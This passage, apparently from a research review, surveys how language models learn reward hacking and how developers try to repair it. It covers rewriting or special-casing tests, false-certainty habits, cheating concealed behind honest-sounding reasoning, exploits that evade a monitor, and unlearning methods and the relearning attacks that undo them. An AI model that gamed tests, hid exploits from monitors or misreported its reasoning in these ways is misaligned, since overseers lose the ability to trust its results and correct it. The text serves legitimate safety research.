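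A simple calculation shows why scarcity matters. Let Δ be the average reward for exploiting minus the average reward for an honest attempt. Suppose that every program compiles, that the exploit always works, and that the model solves a share *s* of problems honestly. Exploiting then earns 3.5 points and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3*s* on average, so

Δ = 3.5 − (0.5 + 3*s*) = 3(1 − *s*).

A model that solves 5% of the problems gains 2.85 points by exploiting, but a model that solves 80% gains only 0.6. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the solve rate *s* is close to zero and exploiting is almost the only way to earn reward.

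Wu and Tang's results are good evidence that an exploit can return because the incentive for it remains. They don't show that a learned habit survived a repair, since nobody had repaired anything and the loophole stayed open throughout. The models also cheated by a different method in the third phase than in the first, so they must have learned at least part of the new method in between, though a general inclination to rewrite the tests may have carried over.

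Yudelson and Ivanov saw exploitation return faster after changing only the prompt. Partway through training, they added a strongly worded warning never to exploit the reward. The exploit rate and the reward both fell briefly, then rose again. The models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts. The warning changed neither the existing weights nor the score for cheating, so both the habit and the incentive remained.

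Exploits can also disappear without any intervention. In one of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to cheat and then stopped, although the environment still rewarded cheating. A single low measurement of cheating during RL is therefore weak evidence of how often the model will cheat later in training.

### Closing the loophole and correcting the reward

The most direct response to a standing incentive is to close the loophole, and this may be enough for a model that exploits only occasionally. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tighter protection of the test environment cut the average exploit rate of language model agents from 6.5% to 0.8%. Their success rate barely changed, at 83.2% in one condition and 82.8% in the other. The protection did not change the models' weights, so the lower exploit rate is no evidence about what they would do if the loophole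 reopened.

Closing the loophole is less helpful for a model that has come to rely on an exploit. The table shows the results for Wu and Tang's models under different training conditions. They measured the exploit rate with the test function editable, and the share of programming problems solved with the function locked.

| Training condition | Phi: exploit rate | Phi: problems solved | Llama: exploit rate | Llama: problems solved |
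|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests locked throughout | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Tests open, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Tests open, penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Tests open, best penalty based on internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The models in the second row would be nearly useless for these problems once someone locked the tests. Phi scored 57.3% on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, compared with 68.2% for the version that never had access to the tests. Phi had apparently kept much of its general ability but stopped using it on tasks that resembled its training. A developer would have to retrain the model or load earlier weights to restore the honest behaviour.

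The penalties in the last two rows worked fairly well, though models trained with them still exploited open tests far more often than the models in the first row did. Wu and Tang applied both penalties from the start of RL, so their results show how to prevent a habit from forming, not how to remove an existing one.

*Countdown-Code* comes closer to testing a repair, because its models had been exposed to the exploit before the penalties began. The model solved an arithmetic puzzle by writing an expression in one file, which a second file checked, and it could edit both files. The researchers first trained several models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which incidentally contained cheating. After this SFT, the models hardly ever cheated. But when RL began, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started exploiting the checker within 100 steps, and it did so in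 over 96% of answers in the final evaluation.

They trained the same SFT model again, this time reducing the reward for a successful cheat from 1 to 1 − *p*, with *p* set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%. True performance recovered and kept improving, to a greater extent than when they told the model in the prompt not to cheat. The stricter of two such prompts drove true performance to zero. The largest penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval, where the model had received no RL, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

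These penalties left some incentive in place. An honest attempt earns *s* on average, so

Δ = (1 − *p*) − *s*.

With *p* = 0.25, cheating earns more reward on average than honest attempts on every puzzle that the model solves less than 75% of the time, but with *p* = 0.75, this is true only of puzzles it solves less than 25% of the time. This probably explains why larger penalties worked better, and why cheating might continue on the hardest puzzles.

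A penalty that depends on detection leaves an incentive to use exploits that go undetected. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the reward favoured some exploits that a monitor could detect and others that it could not. Penalising only the detected ones produced models with a high rate of undetected exploits. If the company taught its judge to penalise "by Friday" but not "within a couple of days", the support assistant would probably learn to use the second phrase.

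A reward can also look correct but still be faulty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New models trained on the repaired rewards performed almost optimally, but in the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Because these models were new, they could not have kept an exploit from earlier training, so the longer training had evidently exposed a remaining fault in the reward.

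The methods in *IR³*, described earlier, train an existing model on a corrected reward, as the company would want to do. The method that rewards only legitimate features also includes a KL penalty to keep the new policy near the old one. The penalty helps preserve legitimate gains but also limits how far the model can move away from the exploit. Golechha and colleagues found another drawback of KL penalties in models that were first learning to cheat. With a higher penalty, a 32-billion-parameter model more often cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore not be a reliable way to confirm a repair.

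### The missing recovery curve

None of these experiments trains a model on a reward until an exploit is established, corrects that reward partway through, and then measures the exploit rate as RL continues. The resulting recovery curve would show most directly how quickly an exploit learned in the weights fades once it is no longer rewarded.

The model with two possible replies, used earlier to study ordinary training, gives a rough idea of what such a curve might look like. Let *P* be the probability of the exploit and *z* its log-odds. The average reward is a constant plus Δ*P*, and its slope with respect to *z* is Δ*P*(1 − *P*). An RL step with learning rate η moves *z* by η times this slope. When *P* is small, the resulting change in *P* is approximately

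change in *P* ≈ ηΔ*P*².

If the corrected reward makes Δ negative, 1/*P* grows by about η|Δ| per step. Reducing the exploit rate from 10% to 1% raises 1/*P* from 10 to 100, an increase of 90. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% requires an increase of 900, which takes ten times as many steps. The exploit rate would fall quickly at first and then very slowly, because RL has few exploits to penalise when the model rarely exploits.

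By the same formula, if the old incentive returned at the same strength, the exploit would take about as many steps to come back as it had taken to fade. A model with a remaining exploit rate of 0.1% would relearn the exploit about 100 times faster than one with a rate of 0.001%, although users would hardly notice a difference between them before the incentive returned.

In real training, lessons from one kind of message affect others, and honest performance changes over time, which changes Δ. *SimHack* (2026) finds, across 325 RL runs on programming problems, that a model's initial tendency to exploit is not enough to predict when exploitation will rise sharply, because training settings and chance also matter. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse, perhaps because honest attempts rarely earned reward once the model reached the hard ones.

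### How to tell survival from relearning

Suppose the company corrects its judge and trains the support assistant until the false promises almost disappear, but they return six months later. The company can't tell the cause from the behaviour alone. The old habit may have survived in the weights, which would mean the repair was inadequate. Or the assistant may have learned the habit again from a later reward, in which case the repair may have been fine and the company needs to find the new fault in its rewards.

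Telling them apart requires a second model that never learned the exploit. The company would start both models from the same checkpoint and train them for the same number of RL steps. The first would train on the flawed judge and then on the corrected one, while the second would train only on the corrected judge. Before going further, the company should check that both models are about equally good at answering questions honestly, because a weaker model gains more reward from exploiting.

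The company would then make two copies of each model and continue training them. One copy of each would receive ordinary updates in which false certainty earns no extra reward, and the other would train again with rewards from the old flawed judge. At regular intervals, the company would pause training and measure how often each copy makes false promises in response to the same messages.

| Under ordinary updates | Under the old flawed judge | Most likely explanation |
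|---|---|---|
| The exploit returns only in the repaired model | Any result | The habit survived the repair |
| The exploit stays away in both | It returns sooner in the repaired model | Part of the habit survived but needs an incentive to reappear |
| The exploit stays away in both | It appears equally fast in both | The repair removed the habit, and the flawed judge taught it again |
| The exploit appears in both | Any result | The ordinary updates reward or teach the exploit themselves |

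Experiments have to measure the exploit with the loophole open, because closing the loophole can hide an exploit that the model would still use. Counting failed attempts with the loophole closed is also useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that studies of reward hacking report whether the behaviour persists when the loophole is closed, and the number of independent runs.

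*Countdown-Code* contains part of this comparison. The researchers trained one copy of the Qwen model on the contaminated examples and another on the same set after removing the fewer than 200 examples that showed cheating. They then ran identical RL on both. The copy trained on clean examples cheated at a rate close to zero throughout RL and reached a true success rate of about 78%, while the other collapsed into cheating. A test before RL would have found almost no cheating in the contaminated model, so models with very low exploit rates can still differ greatly in how readily they learn to exploit.

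Those models had learned to cheat from examples and had not been repaired, so the result does not show how much a repair would leave behind. It does show that the second column of the table can detect something that ordinary testing misses. In another experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on datasets in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples were cheating. All three versions eventually cheated about 80% of the time under RL, but those trained on more cheating examples got there sooner. Comparing only the final exploit rates would have missed this difference, so the company should record how many steps each model takes to start exploiting.

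A single pair of models would not be enough, because chance affects the timing so much. *Shallow Beliefs* used four or five runs for each condition, along with control models trained in an environment with no working exploits. That is a sensible minimum, but it could still miss a modest difference. In *SimHack*, a simulator predicted the start of exploitation more accurately than five real runs of the same training recipe did.

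In version A, the company would need this comparison only if the assistant's replies had entered training data, because optimising the prompt doesn't change the weights.

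## Tests of whether unlearning erases or hides

An engineer who trains the support assistant until it stops making false promises may still not know whether training removed the behavior from the weights or only suppressed it. Researchers who work on unlearning study this problem directly, although mostly for facts. Typically, a developer wants to remove a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, from a model without paying to train a new one.

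In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by aim. Removal methods are meant to take the material out of the weights, while suppression methods are meant to keep it out of the model's replies even if it stays in the weights. They find no theoretical guarantee that the main removal methods remove anything from a large language model, and a good deal of evidence that these methods suppress the material.

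### What the methods optimise

Along with the forget set, most methods use a retain set of examples on which the model's behavior should not change. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the model's probability of replying *y* to message *x*.

Gradient ascent minimises the average of log π(*y* | *x*) over the forget set. The objective doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and it has no lower limit, so long runs tend to wreck the model. Developers often add a second term to train the model on the retain set.

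Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget examples as rejected replies. It compares the model with π_ref, a frozen copy from before unlearning, and minimises the average of

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π/π_ref)),

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*) and β controls how soon the pressure eases. Let ρ = π/π_ref. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes on a reply with 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) times the force of gradient ascent. The factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it is down to about 0.02 once the reply has become a hundred times less likely. This makes collapse much less likely, but it also means that NPO almost stops pushing once the reply is rare, whatever the model still holds internally.

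Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on hidden states, the vectors that pass between a model's layers. If *h*(*x*) is the hidden state at a chosen layer, RMU minimises

‖*h*(*x*_forget) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(*x*_retain) − *h*_ref(*x*_retain)‖²,

where *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* and α are constants. The first term replaces the model's internal picture of the forget examples with noise. The second keeps its picture of everything else close to the original.

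### Rephrasing, probing and retraining

The simplest audit is to ask for the forgotten material in different words. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods this way in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, using multiple-choice questions on biosecurity where guessing scores 25%. The original Zephyr-7B model scored 66.5%. After either RMU or another method, ELM, it scored about 30%. Rephrasing made little difference to the RMU model's score, but one rewording raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%, which an audit using only the original wording would have missed.

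A second audit uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the correct answer from the model's hidden states. Jang and colleagues' probes recovered nothing meaningful from the RMU model. In the ELM model, the same rewording that restored the answers also let the probes recover them from the hidden states.

Four of the other methods also withstood rephrasing, but their models had lost general ability too, which may explain some of that resistance. RMU's 30% also needs careful interpretation, because only about 40% of its answers were in the required format, and roughly 40% of those were right, which is well above chance.

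The third audit, relearning, retrains the model on part of the forget set or on other data and checks whether facts outside the training examples come back. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B using cybersecurity questions, and accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7%. After they retrained the model on 80% of the forgotten facts, it scored 54.6% on the other 20%. The models and questions differ from Jang and colleagues', but together the results suggest that a method can pass the first two audits and fail the third.

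An audit can also credit a model with knowledge it never had. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that adjust a model's input vectors directly until it gives the desired answer. These attacks can make a model output facts it was never trained on, so their success is not evidence that anything survived unlearning. An audit that checks only the model's most likely reply can instead miss knowledge that remains, because a supposedly forgotten answer can rank second and still be quite probable.

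### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by two measurements. Forgetting is reversible if brief retraining brings accuracy on the forget set back to about its original level. It is catastrophic if unlearning also destroys accuracy on the retain set. True deletion requires forgetting that is neither reversible nor catastrophic.

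In one test, Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, was put through 100 successive rounds of unlearning on scientific abstracts and computer code, then retrained once on everything it was supposed to have forgotten. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set after unlearning | Retain set after unlearning | Forget set after retraining | Retain set after retraining |
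|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0% | 52.3% | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Random labels, 0.000003 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 80.5% | 65.3% |
| Random labels, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

(Random labels, as the name suggests, trains the model on wrong answers to the forget examples.)

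The two random-label models look equally ruined after unlearning if judged by accuracy alone, yet one recovers fully and the other hardly at all. Xu and colleagues found that the distance the hidden states had moved did predict recovery, at least for a fixed method of retraining. They also report that only retraining revived models that had collapsed reversibly; rephrased prompts, worked examples and compressing the weights all failed.

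Retraining on the forget set can teach the material again, and the scores above 78.9% suggest that some of this happened. The retain set is better evidence because retraining did not include those texts. Accuracy on them still rose from 0.7% to 65.3%, so the weights must have kept most of what was needed.

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues found no forgetting that was both irreversible and harmless. Retraining on just 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closest with a method that updates only the most influential parameters, followed by weaker retraining. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and retraining on retained data raised it only to 46.9%. With a higher learning rate, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", but these retraining runs did not use the forget set.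 The forgetting was also harmful, as the retain score dropped by 9.6 points in the first case and 14.1 in the second.

The weaker test is more realistic for the company, though, because its later updates would use ordinary customer messages, and nobody would deliberately train the assistant on its old false promises.

### How hidden material comes back

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the hiding mechanism inside two 3-billion-parameter models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. The product is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. Real erasure should shrink the positive contributions, but in most cases the larger change was an increase in the negative ones. The neurons that carried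 the fact were still active, and others now cancelled them out.

If later training disturbs the cancelling neurons, the fact can resurface. Yang and colleagues retrained the Llama version on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on other forgotten questions, on which it had scored 0% before retraining. Its score rose to 68.4% when the original unlearning had used gradient ascent, 52.6% for RMU and 18.3% for NPO. With their proposed method, which penalises growth in the negative contributions, the score after retraining was 14.8%.

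Yang and colleagues also tried harmless retraining on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. They treat an accuracy of a third as random guessing, so a rise from 0% to about 33% is weak evidence that the facts were only hidden, since the model could merely have gone back to guessing. None of the Llama results meaningfully exceeds that level. The worrying exception is the Qwen model unlearned by gradient ascent, which reached 63.6% after training unrelated to the forgotten facts.

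Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that whether harmless data causes relearning depends more on its sentence form than on its topic. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and made a Llama model forget ten of them. The test asked for each author's full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. A second asked for the full names of different authors.

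Name questions about other people restored the forgotten names more strongly than same-author questions did under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions restored the forgotten names within a few updates. The same-author questions restored none, even though they often contain the missing name. Since the authors are fictitious, the model could not have guessed the names or learned them from the questions about other people.

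Unlearning had plausibly taught the model not to answer questions of a certain form, and training on that form reversed this. Yoon and colleagues' remedy fits this reading. They paraphrased the forget set into varied sentence structures before unlearning, which made relearning less effective and reduced the damage to other abilities.

They also rechecked an earlier benchmark that had put topic first. It had given the different datasets different numbers of training steps. With equal steps, and counting the best result along the way, even placeholder Latin text restored forgotten Harry Potter material about as well as passages on the novels. (Counting the best result will flatter every dataset somewhat, but it does so for all of them.)

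If habits behave like these facts, the company should worry more about updates that sound like refund conversations than about updates that mention refunds. For example, it might train the repaired assistant on parcel tracking, where "it will arrive on Friday" is often a justified answer to "when will it arrive?". Training on those examples might bring back the false promises, even though the examples are correct.

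### Methods that claim to resist relearning

Xiao and colleagues explain relearning through the geometry of hidden states. Principal component analysis sorts the directions in which these vectors vary from most to least variable. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. In a linearised model of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction *k* is approximately

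1 − exp(−*c*σ_*k*²*T*),

where σ_*k*² is the variance along that direction, *T* the number of retraining steps and *c* a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 2.3%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss, so unlearning acts on the directions that recover slowly. They tested it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction, and with CIR, an existing technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on questions about 20% of the forgotten facts, before and after retraining on the other 80%. Guessing would score 25%.

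| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MCU does little by itself but adds a useful amount to CIR, which accounts for most of the improvement. The combination is still impressive, since general knowledge scores fell by less than one point. Xiao and colleagues chose the number of directions to remove partly based on the relearning results, which could make the method look better than it is. This hardly matters on cybersecurity, where accuracy after retraining stayed between 31.3% and 33.3% for all five settings in their sensitivity check. On biology, however, the smallest setting gave 36.7%, worse than leaving MCU out.

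*BLADE* makes a different claim. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, aim for unlearning that stays stable over repeated requests and resists extraction by clever prompts. Their forget loss for each token is

max(0, τ log *V* − *H*),

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *H* is the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's prediction and τ is 0.7. Once uncertainty reaches 70% of its maximum, the loss is zero and training leaves that token alone. Before each forgetting step, a few steps on the retain set repair any damage. On a news benchmark, BLADE's combined score for forgetting and retention stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 through four successive requests and a fourfold larger forget set. The strongest rival fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two requests.

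Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on the forget data still degrades BLADE's forgetting. This is unsurprising because BLADE trains only small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, and keeps the original weights frozen. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, including everything it was meant to forget. This makes rollback convenient, as the paper points out, but it also makes the repair about as easy to remove as a line in a prompt.

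BLADE's scores raise a further doubt about such benchmarks. The combined score is a proxy for unlearning, and a model that suppresses answers can beat one that never learned them. Unlearning is supposed to approximate a model retrained without the forgotten authors. On the smallest TOFU task, that retrained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166 and received a combined score of 0.655. BLADE gave them 0.002 and received 0.808. A model never trained on an author can still produce a plausible answer that overlaps with the true one, so pushing the overlap to nearly zero requires treating those questions specially.

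### Training a fresh student

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, started with a best case for unlearning. They took a model that had learned the unwanted material and trained it to imitate one that never had. Its outputs became nearly ideal, but a little fine-tuning brought the old ability back, so matching the right behaviour evidently does not remove the underlying ability.

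They then trained a randomly initialised student model on the unlearned model's outputs. The student learned the unlearned model's behaviour but not the hidden ability, so relearning was much slower. This makes sense because the student never had the old weights, and the outputs contained little that would rebuild them.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and training that copy to match the original unlearned model. Adding more noise makes the result more robust but takes more compute. At the strongest setting, on small synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The method also improved robustness on a more realistic test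 of hazardous knowledge.

A saving of 20–40% on a full training run is little help to a company that downloaded its base model and could never have afforded to train it. It helps a developer who already distils large models into smaller ones more, because they would do the distillation anyway.

For version B, the student would copy any false promises left in the teacher's replies, so the engineer would have to suppress the habit thoroughly before distillation. A habit that appears only under some rare condition might not pass to the student if the distillation messages never include that condition. A rare but useful skill might be lost for the same reason.

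### Why a habit is harder to specify than a fact

The experiments in this section removed facts, texts or abilities, and none tried to unlearn an exploit that a model had learned from a reward. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues note that they haven't tested BLADE even on a broad domain such as unsafe biology. The closest evidence on behaviour comes from work described earlier, including the re-alignment of misaligned models and Yu and colleagues' unlearning of refusals, where the outcome depended on the order of training. Applying the results in this section to version B therefore requires further argument.

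Unlearning a fact starts with a list of examples to forget, whereas in version B the same replies taught both the lookups and the false certainty. Some methods penalize only the words that matter. To make a model forget a book, they would penalize its title but not the common words around it. That won't work well here, because the fault lies in how the words relate to the evidence. "By Friday" is a false promise in one conversation and a correct answer in another, where the bank has confirmed the date.

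Retrain equivalence, the usual standard of success, is also hard to define for a habit. In RL, the assistant's early exploits influenced its later replies, so deleting the bad replies from the log would not give the data a run without exploits would have produced. The nearest equivalent is the control model proposed earlier, which the company trains only on the corrected judge.

Ren and colleagues describe task arithmetic, a method that does not require cleanly separated examples. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted task, records the change in weights Δ, and subtracts a multiple of Δ from the original. The company could in principle train a copy to make even more false promises and subtract the resulting change in weights. The theory supports this when the unwanted task is unrelated to the retained tasks or contradicts them, but false certainty and justified certainty are closely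 related, so subtracting one would probably weaken the other.

Xiao and colleagues' analysis suggests another obstacle. They argue that the directions that resist relearning mostly carry details specific to single examples, while the dominant directions carry patterns common to many. A date or a name may well depend on the resistant directions. A tendency to sound certain across thousands of different messages looks more like a common pattern, which would put it in the dominant directions, where retraining most easily reverses a change. None of these studies measured this for a habit, but the argument is a reason not to expect MCU's results on exam questions to carry over to habits.

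Unlearning a habit is easier than unlearning a fact in one respect. A model that forgets a fact often has no right answer to give instead, and methods that maximise uncertainty can leave it producing nonsense. The assistant has a right answer, which is to state the usual range of three to ten days. The company can train on pairs of good and bad replies to the same message, and doesn't need to make the assistant ignorant about refunds.

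Relearning tests are harder to interpret for habits than for facts, because new training can teach a model from scratch to make false promises, but it can't teach a fictitious author's name that isn't in the training data.

### When suppression may be enough

Ren and colleagues argue that suppression is often enough, provided the model behaves properly under the conditions in which people will use it. That seems right for the support assistant. Most relearning research assumes an adversary who has the weights and wants to recover the removed material, but customers do not want the false promises back and cannot retrain the assistant.

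The company itself can undo the repair, since every routine update is a small relearning experiment. The results above suggest that some updates will do more harm than others. Unrelated data brought back little of what had been unlearned in Xu and colleagues' most resistant case and a great deal in Yang and colleagues' worst one. Updates that share the form of the old exploit are the most suspect. The repair is also at risk when someone replaces the base model or removes an adapter without knowing what it was for.

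Suppression can have side effects even when it works. Ren and colleagues report that some unlearned models still detect forgotten material and respond as if they had never learned it. When a prompt combines a question about forgotten material with an ordinary one, the model may fail at both. An assistant repaired this way might give a vague answer about a customer's delivery address because the same message mentions a refund. The engineer should therefore test mixed messages as well as refund questions on their own.

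Repeating these tests after each update takes little effort compared with erasing the habit. If 300 independently sampled messages produce no false promises, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% for messages of that kind. The sample should include new wordings and new tasks with the same sentence forms.

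## When a prompt's exploit has passed into the weights

Restoring an old prompt restores the old behaviour only if the weights have stayed the same. Suppose the company in version A logs the replies its support assistant writes under the instruction "never express doubt", then fine-tunes its next model on the ones the judge scored highest. The new model may learn from these replies to sound certain even without the instruction. Deleting the instruction from the prompt would then remove only its additional effect, and the company would have version B's problem even though it never ran RL against the judge.

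Something similar happened at OpenAI, with a fairly harmless habit.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

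Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

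Those figures alone would fit a prompt-level exploit, but OpenAI had also rewarded the model during RL for outputs that fitted the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to be higher for outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for outputs for the same task without them. The reward was a proxy for playful, intelligent writing, and mentioning a goblin was an easy way to raise it.

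OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more frequent with the prompt during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions had grown tenfold from 1 in 100 responses to 1 in 10 with the prompt, they might have grown from 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 780 without it. Few people would notice the second increase, but it means that training had changed the weights all users share.

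OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. If the Nerdy users then got ordinary responses, the shares above imply a fall of about two thirds. Deleting the prompt could not affect the remaining third, which came from conversations that had never used it. (Some of those mentions were no doubt legitimate, since people do ask ChatGPT about fantasy games.)

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and those outputs then become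 training examples.

The evidence suggests this loop but does not prove it. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have acted on it directly as well as through the SFT data. Training a second copy without the creature examples would have distinguished the two explanations. In either case, leaving out the Nerdy prompt did not prevent the habit.

A small share of bad examples can also produce a habit that appears mainly in certain settings. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, including one about being bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. This might help explain why OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins in Codex,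 the company's coding agent, which OpenAI calls "quite nerdy".

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the data. That filter was easy to build because a program can search for "goblin", but it can't find false certainty by searching for a keyword.

### Clean outputs from a bad prompt

Even a perfect filter might not be enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed every exploit from a set of outputs and found that training on the rest still taught a model to exploit. They used coding problems that came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by special-casing, which means returning the expected wrong answer for that particular input. The experiment had three steps:

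1. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model did most of the checking, and a manual search caught two or three exploits that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed.

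The fine-tuned model special-cased significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When Azarbal and colleagues trained on honest answers and kept the system prompt in the training examples, the exploit rate fell. Removing the prompt therefore caused the increase.

Their main explanation is that the examples included the model's written reasoning as well as its final code. In half of the reasoning texts, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was incorrect. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to work around the wrong test but then wrote an honest function. Because the system prompt was removed for training, the model learned to think about the tests without being told to, and that thinking would sometimes end in an exploit.

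Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. This works mainly between models that share the same base, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Afterwards, GPT-4o exploited the tests more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high exploit rates to begin with, did so less often. But every model had a higher exploit rate after this training than after training with the prompt left in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

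One reader of the post suggested that filtering might have removed the problems where special-casing comes naturally, leaving an odd selection. Sampling ten answers makes this less of a worry, because even if the model special-cased a problem 80% of the time, ten independent samples would have about an 89% chance of including an honest answer. A more serious gap is that the researchers did not train a model on the final code alone. They agreed in the comments that this would be a valuable test because it would show whether the reasoning is responsible.

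The result comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models exploit rewards today. Still, it gives the support company good reason not to assume that deleting the false promises makes logged replies safe to train on. Any reasoning in the logs about how to sound certain would also be training data. The company would do better to restore the old prompt on the old weights and generate the replies again.

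### Asking for the exploit during training

Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on answers under a more innocuous prompt than the one used to generate them. Inoculation prompting does roughly the opposite. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English when tested without that line, but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction to write in capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals.

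Version B needs this kind of separation, which requires only a description of the unwanted part and no sorting of the training examples.

The earlier two-reply model suggests why this might work. Training pushes on the log-odds of a behaviour in proportion to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the behaviour's current probability. Suppose the support assistant is falsely certain in 10% of its replies by default and in 95% when the prompt asks for certainty. The push is proportional to 0.9 by default and 0.05 with the prompt, which is 18 times weaker. Because the prompt already produces the behaviour, there is less pressure on the weights to change in a way that affects other prompts. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that inoculation makes the data less surprising to the model.

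In one test, researchers first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The inoculation prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. The same method was less effective with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals. In their experiments on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors prevented broad misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention them failed to do so.

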